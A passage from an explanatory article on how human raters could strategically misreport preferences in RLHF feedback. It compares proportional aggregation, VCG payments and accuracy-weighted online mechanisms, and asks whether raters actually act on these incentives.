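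Kim and colleagues instead use an upper limit on the share of raters who rank each response first. If only 45% of raters prefer b to a, no more than 45% can rank b first. For each response, the method finds the lowest share of raters who prefer it to any one rival, and gives the response a probability in proportion to that share.

Suppose 30% of raters hold a≻b≻c, 45% hold b≻a≻c and 25% hold c≻a≻b. The Borda rule returns a if everyone reports honestly, but it returns b if all of b's supporters claim to rank a last. Their lie raises b's probability from 0 to 100%. The table shows the effect of the same lie under the new method.

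| Response | Raters who rank it first | Probability with honest reports | Probability after b's supporters rank a last |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30% | 44% | 30% |
| b | 45% | 36% | 45% |
| c | 25% | 20% | 25% |

The lie still raises b's probability, so the method isn't strategyproof for people who care only about their favourite, but it gives the group no more than its share of the population. The lie also makes c more likely. A supporter of b who values a at more than about 0.64, on a scale where c is 0 and b is 1, would therefore rather the group had been honest.

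Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share w of the raters cannot push its favourite above (1 + w)/2. This limit is weak for small groups, since it would allow 1% of the raters to reach 50.5%. A second limit is tighter when the favourite does badly against some rival. If that 1% supports a response whose worst result against any rival is 30%, the group can't push it above about 23%.

They also simulated manipulation using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A group that misreported its rankings raised its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, and by less than 0.1 points under a version of the new method that moderately favours popular responses. RLHF was better at picking films that people prefer to a random choice, with a win rate of 78% against 60% for the most proportional version of the new method. The new method can match 78%, but only by giving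 up proportionality.

### Paying raters or weighting them by accuracy

Payments can also discourage exaggeration. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals that pay or charge the people who supply feedback, often by extending the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory. Under VCG, each person pays for the loss their report causes everyone else.

For example, suppose one rater would pay $5 to have x instead of y, and two others would pay $2 each to have y instead of x. The model gives x, and the first rater pays $4, the total loss to the other two. If x were worth only $3 to the first rater, claiming $5 would still produce x, but the $4 charge would leave that rater $1 worse off than telling the truth. A developer can therefore take the strength of people's preferences into account without giving them a reason to exaggerate.

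The drawback of payments is that they measure strength of preference in money. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example need the information most and can pay the least for it. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical for real applications.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, add that most payment schemes are designed for a single round of feedback. In repeated rounds, raters have more opportunity to build up influence with false reports. Hao and Duan's mechanism uses no payments. The platform averages the raters' reports, later checks which were accurate, and adjusts each rater's weight in the next round. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is then best for the raters.

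They measure performance by regret, the total extra error compared with relying on the most accurate worker from the start. Under their mechanism, regret grows at most in proportion to √T over T rounds, so the average error per round shrinks towards that worker's. A median of the reports gives workers no reason to lie, but its regret grows in proportion to T because it never gives more weight to the most accurate worker.

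This works only for questions with an answer that the platform can eventually check. Hao and Duan's example is whether a road was congested at a certain time, which pavement sensors can settle afterwards. No later measurement will settle whether a model should have been more cautious. If the developer used the majority view as the correct answer, raters would gain influence by predicting the majority, and their feedback would no longer show the disagreement the developer wanted to learn about.

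In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan consider annotators who may be lazy as well as dishonest. One of their aims is to prevent annotators from settling on uninformed answers. For example, if annotators were rewarded for agreeing, they could all earn the reward by picking the first response each time. The paper proposes a mechanism called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but the authors had not yet proved that it has the incentive properties they want.

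### Do raters act on these incentives?

All of this describes what raters could gain, but none of these researchers observe people who are trying to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove theorems about hypothetical raters, Kim and colleagues simulate a group's misreports, and Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the choices in their data as sincere.

Hao and Duan point to strategic reporting in related settings. Some weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence over a platform's combined forecast. Many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, falsely claim in screening questions to have the required background, experience or device so that they can take better-paid work.

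The second case shows that people who do this kind of work will lie when it pays and nobody checks. But those workers gain money at once by lying about themselves, while a rater who misreports a preference gains only a small change in a model they may never use. Most paid annotators are probably more tempted to save effort than to steer the model. Companies, campaign groups, and members of the public who take part in a consultation because they care about the outcome have more reason to be strategic.

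Ordinary comparison data would not easily reveal this behaviour, because a rater who gives consistent answers in order to exaggerate looks like a careful rater. Some people may also corrupt feedback to damage a model. Researchers usually study that threat separately, by assuming that an attacker controls part of the data.

### Does it help to keep raters in the dark?

Conitzer and colleagues point out that raters may be less likely to lie when they don't know what the others reported, but this applies to some lies more than others. Burying a rival can backfire, as in the example with 15 raters, and that risk is harder to judge without seeing the other reports, so a cautious rater has a reason to be honest.

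A rater needs no such knowledge to benefit from exaggerating. Suppose a method has unlimited data and picks the behaviour with the highest total reported reward. Let f be one rater's true reward and g the total reported by everyone else. If the rater reports honestly, the method maximises f + g. If the rater doubles every weight, it maximises 2f + g. The behaviour chosen after doubling has at least as high a value of 2f + g as the one chosen after an honest report, and no higher a value of f + g, so its f can't be lower. Doubling therefore never hurts the rater and sometimes helps, whatever the others report. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, exaggeration always helps at least a little.

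A large group protects against a single exaggerator better than secrecy does. If 1,000 raters have equal influence, one who answers with 100% consistency instead of 73% shifts the fitted model's choices by less than 0.03 percentage points. If 100 raters do this, the choices shift by 2.7 points. The raters don't have to coordinate, because each of them gains by exaggerating alone.
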